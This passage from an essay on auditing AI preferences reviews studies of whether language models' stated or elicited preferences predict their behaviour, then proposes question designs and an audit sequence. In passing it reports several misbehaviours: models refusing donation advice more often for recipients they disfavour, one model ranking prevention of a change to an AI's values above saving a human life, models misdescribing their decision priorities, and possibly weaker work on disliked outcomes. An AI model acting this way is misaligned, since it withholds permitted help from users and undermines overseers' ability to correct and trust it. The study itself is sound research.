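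The instruction improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to do better and the judges could tell when they did. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the instruction's win rate of 76.8% corresponds to a score difference of about 1.20. Preferred outcomes had no detectable average effect, and the top of their interval, 53.6%, corresponds to a difference of 0.14. If preferred outcomes helped at all on average, their effect was probably no more than about an eighth as large as the instruction's.

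The choice of tasks depended on this control. *Do LLMs Have Desires*, Ackerman's online account of the project, reports that a strongly worded instruction did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. Those tests therefore could not have shown the effect of an incentive.

Some simple explanations for the null result failed further checks. Larger gaps between the two utilities did not reliably produce larger gaps in quality, and letting the models reason before writing the essays made no difference. Pieces written for preferred outcomes also did no better than the uninstructed pieces for the children's hospital (48.6%), although the instructed pieces had easily beaten those uninstructed pieces.

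### What the null result leaves open

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the elicited preferences "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives". Their evidence supports this well for writing quality in these competitions, but less well as a general claim.

A model could prefer one outcome to another and still put the same effort into every request, just as a doctor who would rather save a friend than a stranger may treat both with equal care. This is plausible because developers train models to be helpful whatever the task. The model's preferences could then have no effect on the quality of an essay it writes but a large effect on which of two projects it chooses to fund.

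The prompts also left out what would happen if another entry won. The religion rankings had many rescues of 1,000 people at the top and many rescues of one person at the bottom, so a win could seem to matter a lot. It would matter much less if the model assumed that the other entrants' sponsors had equally good projects. As in the two-goods example, the value of a choice depends on what the respondent assumes about everything else.

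A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires* suggested that the models could tell the scenario was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the models' work, and that the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because training may have taught models to avoid helping with biological weapons even in an obvious fiction without teaching them to try harder for a fictional rescue.

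Models may put less effort into outcomes they dislike, even if they don't put more into outcomes they like. Zhou and Ackerman did not elicit utilities for the harmful outcomes, but a model would presumably rank funding for biological weapons below no funding at all. If so, the models did worse work for at least some outcomes they disliked. The main experiment provides weak evidence of the same effect. Among the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps, the preferred side won 57.3%, and *Do LLMs Have Desires* attributes a rise in the win rate at the largest gaps to poorer work for disliked policies.

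### Advice and refusals

Preferences predicted behaviour much better in an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (Slama, Souly and colleagues, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026). The researchers asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between 72 possible recipients of donations, two at a time. They turned the choices into Elo scores for the recipients, then asked the models for advice in separate conversations.

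| Behaviour | Correlation with the preference ranking, across the five models |
|---|---|
| Which of two recipients the user should donate to | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| How to distribute $100,000 among 36 recipients | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| How often the model refused to advise (more for less-preferred recipients) | 0.57 to 0.83 |

The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which Slama and colleagues note may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. Still, the ordering held in a new conversation with a new purpose, so it isn't just a reaction to one wording. A biased ordering could also affect real donations.

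The $100,000 question comes closer to testing a whole rule, because the model must set all 36 amounts together. Maximizing the total of the fitted scores, counted once per dollar, would mean giving everything to the top recipient. The reported correlations imply that the models instead varied the amounts along much of the ranking. This doesn't show that they prioritized sharing. A request to distribute money already suggests dividing it, and a donor who thinks each recipient has less use for the second $10,000 than for the first would divide it too.

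Refusals are better evidence of transfer, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. Slama and colleagues resent each request up to 100 times until the model gave advice, and counted the attempts. A controversial recipient might both rank low and make a model reluctant to advise, so the counts don't show that dislike caused the refusals. The reasons for refusing also changed with the ranking. Three of the models called donation a personal decision in 96–99% of their refusals about the most-preferred quarter of recipients, compared with 51–61% for the least-preferred quarter.

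Slama and colleagues found results similar to Zhou and Ackerman's for the quality of work. They asked models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would help a user win money for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, by less than one percentage point, one was slightly less accurate, and two showed no relationship. They found no effect on complex tasks in which models act as agents.

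An auditor could therefore predict these models' donation advice fairly well from their pairwise choices, but would learn almost nothing about how well the models answer questions.

### The same choice inside different tasks

Models usually make choices in the course of some larger task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* tested whether the task affects those choices by placing pairwise questions in five contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a video blog, and a neutral version with only the question. The model could reason briefly in that context before answering A or B. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices in all.

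In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as "vibes" and life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts. They differed significantly in 37% of the 300 tests. To see how much ordinary variation could explain, the researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with reworded questions and with different randomness settings. Rewording produced a significant difference in 10% of tests and changing the randomness setting in 5%, compared with 37% for changing the context, the same rate as across all models.

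The shifts also went in the same direction for all five models, which ranked countries in the Global South higher than their own average in the video script and countries in the Global North higher in the neutral version. An audit that uses plain questions, as most do, would therefore have overstated how much these models favour the Global North in other contexts.

The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in seven regions, sums of money, animals saved and changes to the model itself. The overall order was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but on average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video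 script and for none in the other contexts.

Exchange rates varied more across contexts than rankings did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest, averaged across the models. This ratio was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The exchange rates in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* differ from Mazeika and colleagues' rates, which count units, such as American lives per Japanese life. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* divides the utility of one outcome by the utility of another, with "no change" fixed at zero. Suppose preventing a death has a utility of 1.5 and a gift of money has 0.5, for a ratio of 3. If the utility of the money falls to 0.25 in another context, the ratio doubles to 6, although the gap between the two outcomes grows only from 1 to 1.25. The ratio of the highest to the lowest of five estimates also includes some sampling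 error, so it would be above 1 even if nothing had changed. The typical shift between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55.

The rank shifts are harder to dismiss, because the researchers tested them against sampling error. But they say they can't tell whether the model's preferences changed or only its prediction of what the user wanted. A model that writes a Reddit post may choose what a typical Reddit user would say, and in the video script it writes in the first person on the user's behalf.

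### Separating beliefs from costs in medical decisions

When the results of a choice are uncertain, an auditor also has to know what the model believes. Suppose a model has to call each patient ill or healthy, and p is the probability that the patient is ill. The expected harm is p × (harm of a missed illness) if the model says "healthy" and (1 − p) × (harm of a false alarm) if it says "ill". If the model believes that the patients at which it switches from "healthy" to "ill" have a 20% chance of being ill, it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it makes the same decisions but believes that those patients have a 50% chance of being ill, it treats the two mistakes as equally bad.

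*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a three-step method that elicits beliefs separately.

1. Show the model a patient's record and ask for the probability that the patient has the condition.
2. In a separate prompt, show it the same record and ask it to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer the decision.
3. Find the costs of a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explain the decisions, given the probabilities from step 1.

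The last step uses a three-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula. In one example, the probability of illness is 20%, and the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 6 for a missed illness and 0.5 for a deferral. The expected penalties are then 0.8 for diagnosing illness, 1.2 for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should usually defer. As with β and the lead, only the ratios of the penalties are identifiable.

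Yamin and colleagues applied the method to heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They also asked each model directly what costs it would use. The table shows how often a model's decisions matched the lowest-cost option under its reported costs and under the fitted costs. In the last column, the decision prompt included the model's own probability from step 1, and the costs come from a new fit.

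| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models' stated priorities matched their decisions poorly. They often gave more weight to missed illnesses, relative to false alarms, than the decisions implied. Asking how bad each error would be in a specific patient's case improved the match for two models and worsened it for the other two.

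This comparison favors the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to fit the decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings. Any costs that set the penalty for deferring low enough will reproduce those decisions, so a high match there is little evidence of how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

The last column of the table shows that when the prompt repeated the probability a model had reported, the models became more decisive and the fitted cost of deferral rose. A model with fixed costs that had already based its decisions on that probability would have made the same decisions again. So either the models originally based their decisions on a different probability, or they weigh mistakes differently when a prompt mentions a number. Yamin and colleagues favour the second interpretation. They showed that random errors in the reported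 probabilities would hardly change the fitted costs, but a consistent gap between the probability a model reports and the one it acts on would be harder to rule out.

The researchers then told the models which costs to use. The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction, though some stopped short or overshot. A minority moved the wrong way, most often for DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 with high reasoning was most often the closest to the target. A forecast of how much the models' decisions would improve if they adopted the new costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement. The correlation rose to 0.91 when the researchers used the costs fitted after the instruction, but that calculation explains the new decisions rather than forecasting them.

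### Stated principles and particular cases

*Alignment Revisited* makes a similar comparison without numerical costs. It paired 23 general questions with concrete scenarios and measured how often a model endorsed a principle across ten rewordings of the question and how often it followed that principle in the scenarios. If a model endorses a principle every time and follows it in 60% of scenarios, the deviation is 0.4. The mean deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The paper excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave too many neutral answers to the general questions.

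Some of these deviations are consistent with a stable priority. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It also steered a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but refused to steer it into two people to save five. The paper interprets the refusal as a switch from a utilitarian principle to one that forbids the harm. But a single set of weights could explain all three answers. If the model counts 1 for each pedestrian saved and −3 for each person the car is steered into, the first swerve is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and the second is worth 5 − 6 = −1.

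In other pairs, the general question and the scenarios are about different things. One general question asks whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, while the scenarios ask the model to choose a partner as Peter or as Kate. The general question is about how people behave, so answering it doesn't commit the model to any principle. The scenarios are still informative, because the model chose the more attractive partner as Peter and the richer one as Kate, although the two descriptions differed only in name and gender. It justified Kate's choice without mentioning gender.

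Yamin and colleagues give stronger evidence that models misdescribe their priorities, because they asked models how bad specific mistakes would be and then checked the answers against the models' decisions about the same mistakes.

### Three explanations for a failed prediction

If the model gives each good to *a* when asked about each one separately, but splits the goods when it allocates them together, a forecast based on benefit to *a* has failed. Three explanations fit this result.

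| Explanation | Why a got each good in the separate questions | Why the goods were split in the joint decision |
|---|---|---|
| No stable priority | The wording happened to favour a | The wording happened to favour a split |
| A priority that depends on context | The model favours a when the question is about one good | It favours even sharing when the question is about a division |
| A stable priority, wrongly inferred | The model wants a to have 60%, and giving a the good came closer | One good each comes closest to 60% |

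If the model has no stable priority, the fitted utilities are useless to the auditor outside the original questions. If the priority depends on context, the auditor can still measure it in the contexts that matter. If the priority is stable but was inferred wrongly, fitting a better statistical model to the same choices, or asking different questions, might reveal a priority that predicts both results.

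To distinguish context dependence from instability, a study has to show that choices are consistent within each context and differ between contexts by more than rewording would explain. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* shows this for the country rankings. Slama and colleagues' results on donation advice are also evidence of some stable priorities, at least for that kind of choice. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained linear probes on two models and found a direction in their internal activations that tracked their choices between tasks as those choices shifted across prompts. The shifts therefore seem to match orderly changes inside the models, though these could represent either the model's own preference or that of the persona it has adopted.

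Distinguishing context dependence from a wrong inference is harder. A model whose one stable priority is to write what its readers expect would still produce different rankings in a news article and a Reddit post. All three explanations fit Zhou and Ackerman's null result and most of the deviations in *Alignment Revisited*. Yamin and colleagues can check for one source of wrong inference, mistaken assumptions about the models' beliefs, but only if the models act on the probabilities they report.

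A more direct way to test for wrong inference is to fit a model that allows for mistakes. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) did this for three social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by contributing less but everyone suffers if all the players do so. The fitted model has weights for a player's own payoff, the others' payoff, inequality and the environment, and separate parameters for sources of error such as short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating the last action, and random lapses.

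Two players can value the outcomes identically but choose differently because they give the future different weights. Suppose a contribution costs a player 2 now and brings a benefit worth 5 in the next round. A player who weights both rounds equally sees a net gain of 3 and contributes. A player who gives the next round a weight of 0.3 sees a net loss of 0.5 (−2 + 0.3 × 5 = −0.5) and keeps the money. An analyst who assumes perfect planning would wrongly conclude that the second player cares less about the benefit.

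Abels and colleagues found that preferences from 15 established questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how language models played three games. However, models fitted to play in one game had some predictive value in the others. This is the best evidence here that the standard measures fail because they infer the wrong priorities, since something in the choices did carry over between games. The evidence is limited because the games resemble one another. The prompts also assigned the language models one of 24 personas with specified values, so the consistency between games may partly reflect those instructions.

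Their utility function applies to the running totals over all rounds, so unlike a score model fitted to isolated rounds, it can represent a dislike of inequality that can't be split into separate scores for each round.

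## Which questions and tests can tell the candidate priorities apart?

A local comparison hides some priorities because it leaves out the other cases. An auditor can include those cases by asking about complete rules, stating what has already happened elsewhere, or having the respondent decide several cases together.

### Comparing whole rules

Suppose a respondent in the two-goods example puts weight w on even sharing and the remaining 1 − w on benefit to a. The auditor asks whether it is better to give both goods to a (rule aa) or one to each person (rule ab). Rule aa totals 1 − w and rule ab totals w + 0.5(1 − w), so rule ab is better exactly when w is above 1/3.

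This one question separates two respondents who agreed on every local comparison. The one who cares only about family (w = 0) chooses aa, while the one with w = 0.9 chooses ab. The question also requires fewer assumptions because both rules are complete. The respondent doesn't have to imagine a background, and it doesn't matter whether they would have averaged the gains or taken the largest.

If the respondent makes no errors, the answer shows only whether w is above or below 1/3. Comparing other pairs of rules doesn't narrow the range further, because almost any w ranks them the same way. Noisy answers can reveal more. Rule ab leads aa by (3w − 1)/2, and aa leads bb by 1 − w. If the respondent chooses ab over aa exactly as often as aa over bb, the two leads are equal and w must be 0.6, whatever β is. This works only if β is the same for both questions and the answers aren't unanimous. The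 respondent with a w of 0.9 and a β of 22 would choose ab over aa practically every time, so the frequency wouldn't show how large the lead is.

A "can't decide" option also helps. If the respondent chooses it whenever the lead is below 25% of the total, as in the earlier example, that answer means w is between 0.23 and 0.45.

Leaving a compromise out of the rules on offer can hide the one the respondent likes best. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, give the example of an automated car with two driving policies. Policy A is comfortable but slow, and policy B is fast but uncomfortable. 60% of people prefer A to B, but a majority prefers a third policy to either of them. The third policy picks A or B at random, each half the time, and so does acceptably well on both comfort and speed. The example is invented, though the paper's own user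 study showed a similar pattern. Similarly, an auditor who compared only aa with bb would never find out that the respondent wanted one good each.

### Stating the background

The auditor can get the same information from a question about one case by adding a sentence: "Person a already has good 1. Who should get good 2?" Giving good 2 to a produces rule aa and giving it to b produces rule ab, so the respondent chooses b exactly when w is above 1/3.

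Earlier, three sets of priorities produced the same 75% choice rate for a in every local comparison. The table shows how often each respondent would give good 2 to a when told who has good 1, if β stays the same.

| Priorities | Nothing stated | a has good 1 | b has good 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to a only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Proportionality, 0.6 to 0.4 | 75% | 16% | 98% |
| Even sharing 0.9, benefit to a 0.1 | 75% | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

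If the auditor says that a has good 1 and asks twenty times, the expected counts for a are 15, 3 and 0.

The auditor doesn't need to know any formulas to use this test. If all of a respondent's priorities are separable, the frequencies are the same whatever the stated background, so a clear change shows that some priority isn't separable, though this may be harmless. For example, a respondent who always favours a, but more strongly when a has nothing, might answer a in 95% of cases against one background and 75% against the other. The best rule would still be aa.

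The answer could also change because of the wording. Mentioning that a already has something may suggest that the questioner wants a fair answer, as the low figure for women employees may have done in Chang and colleagues' hiring experiment. As a control, the auditor can say that a third person, c, received an earlier good. This mentions past allocations without putting a or b ahead, so a respondent who wants a and b to have equal amounts has no reason to change their answer. If the answers change just as much, the auditor has measured a reaction to the mention of past allocations.

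The question has to state all the background that matters to the choice. "Person a already has good 1" is enough when there are two goods, but when there are twenty, the respondent still has to guess who received the other eighteen. The auditor could instead say that nineteen goods have been allocated, that a received eleven of them, and that this is the last one.

Nineteen goods can be divided between two people, a and b, in 524,288 ways, but a respondent who cares only about how many each person gets would treat these as just 20 backgrounds, one for each number of goods a could hold, from 0 to 19. A respondent whose target is for person a to hold 60% of all twenty goods gives the last one to a if a has 11 of the others and to b if a has 12. From that switch, the auditor can infer that the target is between 57.5% and 62.5%. If the answers contain no errors, the auditor can find the switch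 in at most five questions by halving the range each time.

### Using unequal goods to narrow the weight

With two equal goods, respondents with w = 0.4 and w = 0.9 give the same answers if neither makes errors. The auditor can tell them apart by using choices where a has to give up more to reach equality.

Suppose a has good 1, and good 2 is worth k times as much, where k is at least 1. Benefit to a is now a's share of the total value, and even sharing is twice the smaller of the two people's shares. If b gets good 2, a's share is 1/(1 + k), and the rule's total is (1 + w)/(1 + k). If a gets both goods, the total is 1 − w. Giving good 2 to b therefore gives the higher total when w is above k/(k + 2).

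| Value of good 2 compared with good 1 | b should get good 2 if w is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.33 |
| 2 times | 0.50 |
| 6 times | 0.75 |
| 18 times | 0.90 |

A respondent who gives b a good worth six times as much, but not one worth 18 times as much, has a weight between 0.75 and 0.90.

Weights below 1/3 still can't be told apart, because all respondents with such weights want a to have as much as possible. This is harmless as long as the system only divides goods between these two people, since the same rule is best for every weight below 1/3.

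### Putting past allocations into each case

A system that runs for years can include the background in every case it handles. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that suggests which organization should receive each donation from a food transport service. Stakeholders disagreed about how to balance equity and efficiency. Each built a computational model of their own views, and the models voted on their behalf. According to lecture slides by Procaccia (2026), three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers took part.

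If a question describes two organizations only by their size and distance, participants who want to share donations evenly over time can't show this preference. They can show it in a single answer if they are also told that one organization received a donation yesterday and the other has had none for two months.

Once the cases include what each person has already received, a score model can represent rule ab too. Suppose the fitted scores add 0.5 for a and subtract 1 for every good a person has already received. For good 1, a scores 0.5 and b scores 0, so a gets it. For good 2, a scores −0.5 and b still scores 0, so b gets it. The same scores led to rule aa when the cases had no history. The Bradley-Terry model hasn't changed, but "a, who has nothing" and "a, who has one good" are now separate options with different scores.

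This depends on recording the right history. If the description gives only the date of the last donation, a participant who cares about yearly totals might unknowingly favour an organization that last received a donation three weeks ago but has received far more than the others this year. A history also omits future donations. If the service knows that one organization will receive a large donation tomorrow, a rule that uses only the history may send that organization today's donation as well.

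### Learning the weights when the priorities are known

Flanigan and Si outline a more general method for people, which they call priority-aware learning, but they do not test it.

1. Ask the respondent to describe in words how the rule should and shouldn't behave.
2. Translate each priority into a formula that gives every rule a number.
3. Ask comparison questions. For each one, use the formulas to calculate the combined gain of every priority. Each answer then rules out some of the possible weights.
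4. Ask the respondent to explain their answers. If an explanation reveals another priority, add it to the list and reinterpret the earlier answers.

Suppose a respondent says that *a* should get about 60% of the goods, but that they would also like to help *b*, who is a relative. We can translate this into a weight of *w* on proportionality, with a target of 0.6 for *a*, and a weight of 1 − *w* on benefit to *b*. When asked about each good separately, the respondent usually names *a*.

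An analyst who fits a score model installs aa, which gives both goods to a. In priority-aware learning, the analyst calculates that proportionality favours a by an average of 0.20 and that benefit to b favours b by 0.50. If proportionality has weight w and benefit to b has weight 1 − w, the lead of a is 0.20w − 0.50(1 − w), so a preference for a implies that w is above about 0.71. One good each is the best rule whenever w is above about 0.42, so the analyst installs ab or ba. The same answers lead to a different rule because the analyst knows that the preference for a comes from a target and not from a wish to give a everything.

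The analyst also needs to know how the respondent combines the gains. If this respondent goes by the largest gain instead of the average, a leads only when w is above about 0.56. This doesn't change the recommendation here, but it might in a closer case. With a large system, nobody can calculate the gains against every background, but Flanigan and Si note that a sample of backgrounds is enough to approximate many ways of combining the gains.

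Knowing the formulas doesn't help with a perfectly inseparable priority such as even sharing, because it still cancels out of every local comparison. If the question specifies that a has good 1, even sharing no longer cancels. Giving good 2 to a then changes even sharing by −1, so a's lead is −w + 0.5(1 − w), and each answer puts w above or below 1/3. The method therefore also needs questions that state the background, at least for priorities of this kind.

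### When the translation is wrong

People rarely state their priorities as formulas, and some translation errors matter much more than others.

In the example with unequal goods, even sharing was measured as twice the smaller share. Another reasonable formula is 1 minus the square of the gap between the two shares. When the goods are equal, both formulas give 1 if each person gets one good and 0 if one person gets both. They give different values when the shares are unequal but each person gets something. Under the squared formula, a respondent who gives b the good worth six times as much, but not the one worth 18 times as much, has a weight between 0.64 and 0.83 instead of between 0.75 and 0.90.

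This error has little effect. With twenty equal goods, the best rule gives ten to *a* under the original formula and eleven under the squared one. The example supports Flanigan and Si's argument that the numbers need not be exact, and that an approximate set of priorities may be more faithful than a score model that can't represent some priorities at all.

But a translation can also reintroduce the original mistake. Suppose the respondent says "a should get more than b", meaning a target of 0.6, but the analyst translates this as benefit to a and installs aa, giving both goods to a, as a score model would. Asking who should get good 2 when a already has good 1 would expose the error, because the respondent would usually say b.

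The auditor can also check a translation by asking about one priority at a time, as Bhatia and colleagues did when they had people compare driving policies separately on criteria such as safety and aggressiveness. Suppose there are four goods to divide between two people, three worth 1 and one worth 3. One rule gives one person the three small goods and the other the large one, so each gets a value of 3. Another rule gives each person two goods, so one gets a value of 4 and the other 2. Asking which split is more even, leaving everything else aside, shows whether "evenly" refers to value or to the number of goods.

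The first step of the procedure is less reliable with a language model. Yamin and colleagues found that the costs models reported in medical cases often matched their decisions poorly, so it is better to treat a model's account of its priorities as a source of candidates to test than as a finished list.

### Choosing when several candidates remain

Even good questions may leave several sets of priorities that fit the answers. Skalse and colleagues' framework provides a yes-or-no test of whether all of them lead to the same result. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure how much loss the ambiguity could cause. They keep every reward function compatible with the data, calculate the loss from each possible choice under each function, and pick the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. They also report that loss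 so that the user can decide whether it is acceptable.

An earlier version of the paper, *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, gives the example of a driver who is late and does 100 km/h where the limit is 50. The task is to predict the driver's speed when they aren't late. If they always drive fast, it will be 100, and if they drive fast only when late, it will be 50. Predicting 75 gives the smallest worst-case error, 25 rather than 50, even though both explanations rule out that speed.

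Their simulation applies the same reasoning to a larger set. The learner uses demonstrations, comparisons of single trips, and comparisons of whole policies to estimate how strongly a simulated person, Alice, prefers one driving policy to another. After six pieces of such feedback, the strength of her preference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02 across the compatible reward functions. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary compatible reward function could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true value, which the learner could not have known, was 0.39, so the robust estimate was off by 0.19.

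The method is easy to apply to the two goods when the auditor has asked only for local comparisons. The loss is each rule's regret under each candidate.

| Candidate priorities | Regret of aa | Regret of ab or ba | Regret of bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to a only | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Proportionality, 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Even sharing 0.9, benefit to a 0.1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Largest regret | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

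The robust choice is one good each, with a regret of 0.50 at most. A designer who fits a score model risks 0.85 and has no warning of it. (If the designer can choose a rule by lottery, picking aa with a probability of 37% and one good each otherwise lowers the largest average regret to about 0.31. The respondent still has to live with whichever rule comes up.)

This guarantee covers only the candidates in the table. Suppose the goods are two volumes of one novel, and the respondent puts a weight of 0.9 on keeping them together and 0.1 on benefit to a. Keeping them together is perfectly inseparable, because giving volume 1 to a is good if a has volume 2 and equally bad if b has it. This respondent therefore also names a in 75% of local comparisons, with the same β of 22. Their regret is 0 for aa, 0.95 for splitting the volumes, and 0.10 for bb. Adding this candidate to the table raises the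 largest regret of ab from 0.50 to 0.95, and the robust choice changes to aa, whose regret is at most 0.85.

So the designer who left this candidate out would have chosen a different rule and reported an incorrect limit of 0.50. Lazzati and Metelli assume that the true reward function is in the set, which is a strong assumption here. Their reward functions also add up over steps, so the set would leave out the priorities of sharing evenly and keeping the volumes together unless the description of each step records what everyone already has.

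The largest regret also depends on how we scale the priorities, because we find it by comparing losses under different priorities. In this example, proportionality has a range of only 0.70, while benefit to a has a range of 1. Stretching proportionality to a range of 1 raises its regret for aa from 0.30 to 0.43. This doesn't change the choice here, but scaling could change it in other cases.

Asking another question is usually the best response when the largest regret is high. When told that a already has volume 1, a respondent who wants to keep the volumes together almost always gives volume 2 to a, and one who cares only about a does so 75% of the time. If nearly all of twenty answers give volume 2 to b, both of these priorities become implausible. That leaves only proportionality and even sharing, and giving a and b one volume each has zero regret under both.

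An auditor who wants a forecast faces the same problem as the person predicting the driver's speed. If the system starts allocating both goods at once, a will receive 100% if the priority is benefit to a, and 50% if it is proportionality. Forecasting 75% minimizes the maximum error, at 25 percentage points, but neither priority would produce that share. It would therefore be more useful to report both forecasts and say which question would decide between them.

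### What these questions cost

Whole-rule comparisons reveal a lot, but there can be too many rules to compare. In *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026) show that a learner trying to recover a person's ranking of complete sequences of actions must include every sequence in at least one question if the ranking can take any form. The number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, and asking too few questions can lead to an arbitrarily large error. With twenty goods and two people, there are 1,048,576 rules, so comparing them two at a time would take at least 524,288 questions.

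To avoid this, Drago and colleagues assume that the value of a sequence is the sum of the rewards for its steps. This makes the problem manageable, but it assumes separability again if the steps don't record what has already happened.

An auditor can usually do better with a weaker assumption. If only the number of goods each person receives matters, the million rules reduce to 21 possible divisions, with 210 pairs to compare. If the auditor also knows which priorities are involved, a handful of questions may be enough, as in the table of unequal goods. These reductions depend on assumptions about the form of the priorities, so the auditor should use some of the saved questions to test those assumptions.

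Whole rules are also hard to judge. Nobody can read the full rule of a large system, so the auditor has to summarize it, for instance as "a gets 12 goods and b gets 8." Respondents can react only to what the summary includes. Someone who wants the most valuable goods to go to the neediest person can't tell from these numbers whether that happens.

In a batch question, the respondent decides several cases together and doesn't have to judge a summary. A batch of ten equal goods can reveal the respondent's target share fairly precisely. If they get as close to their target as they can and give six of the goods to recipient a, their target share for a is between 0.55 and 0.65. But a system that handles 1,000 different goods has 499,500 possible batches of two and more than 8 trillion batches of five, so the auditor can test only a tiny fraction of them.

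Batches also need their own controls. If a is listed first, a model that alternates between recipients in the order listed gives three of five goods to a, as would a model with a target of 0.6. If the auditor lists b first, the alternating model gives only two to a, while the model with the target still gives three. To test whether a model is equalizing within each batch or in total, the auditor can tell it that a received everything in the previous batch, as in the earlier example of the two pots of money.

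Stated backgrounds take the least work to use, but they are hypothetical. A model told in one sentence that a has good 1 might answer differently from a model that reads the same fact in a long log of its own decisions. It might overlook the entry in the log, or recognize the short question as a test of fairness. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's study, when asked, usually recognized identical applications as a test. The auditor can reduce the difference by presenting the history in the format the deployed system will use, and can measure it by letting the system allocate a series of goods in a realistic trial. If the answers to the short questions predict the system's choices in the trial, the auditor has some reason to rely on them for cases the trial didn't cover.

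### An audit sequence

Suppose an AI system allocates goods one at a time, and its operator plans to give it a memory. The following sequence starts with the questions that take the least effort and moves to more demanding ones only if the candidate priorities still predict different choices.

1. **Decide what the audit has to predict.** If the operator only wants to know what the system does now, count its decisions and their overall effects. The remaining steps are for a system whose conditions will change, or whose priorities someone wants to copy.
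2. **Ask local comparisons in the format the system uses.** Ask each one in a fresh conversation, put the options in both orders, and allow "can't decide". Record the frequencies as well as the majority answers.
3. **List the priorities that could explain the answers, and write a formula for each.** The model's own explanations, the developer's documents and the people affected by the decisions can all suggest candidates. Include priorities that local comparisons can't detect, such as sharing evenly and keeping goods together. A good fit to the local comparisons is no reason to leave these out.
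4. **Work out what each candidate predicts under the new conditions.** If they all predict the same thing, the ambiguity is harmless and the audit can stop. If they don't, calculate the largest error or regret that the ambiguity could cause.
5. **Ask the stated-background question on which the candidates disagree most.** For the two goods, this means saying that a already has good 1. Also ask the reverse question, in which b has it, and a control question in which the earlier good went to someone else.
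6. **Narrow the weights or targets, but only if they still affect the prediction.** Change the relative value of the goods, or the number that each person has already received, until the answer switches.
7. **Test the surviving candidates on joint decisions, or on a series of decisions with a memory.** Make the trial realistic, and make sure that compromises are possible. If the system does something that no candidate predicted, return to step 3. The list may be missing a priority, or the model may treat hypothetical questions differently from real ones.
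8. **Report all the candidates that remain, what each one predicts, and the largest error.** List the candidates that the audit rejected too, with the answers that ruled them out, so that a reader who thinks of another priority can check whether anyone tested it.
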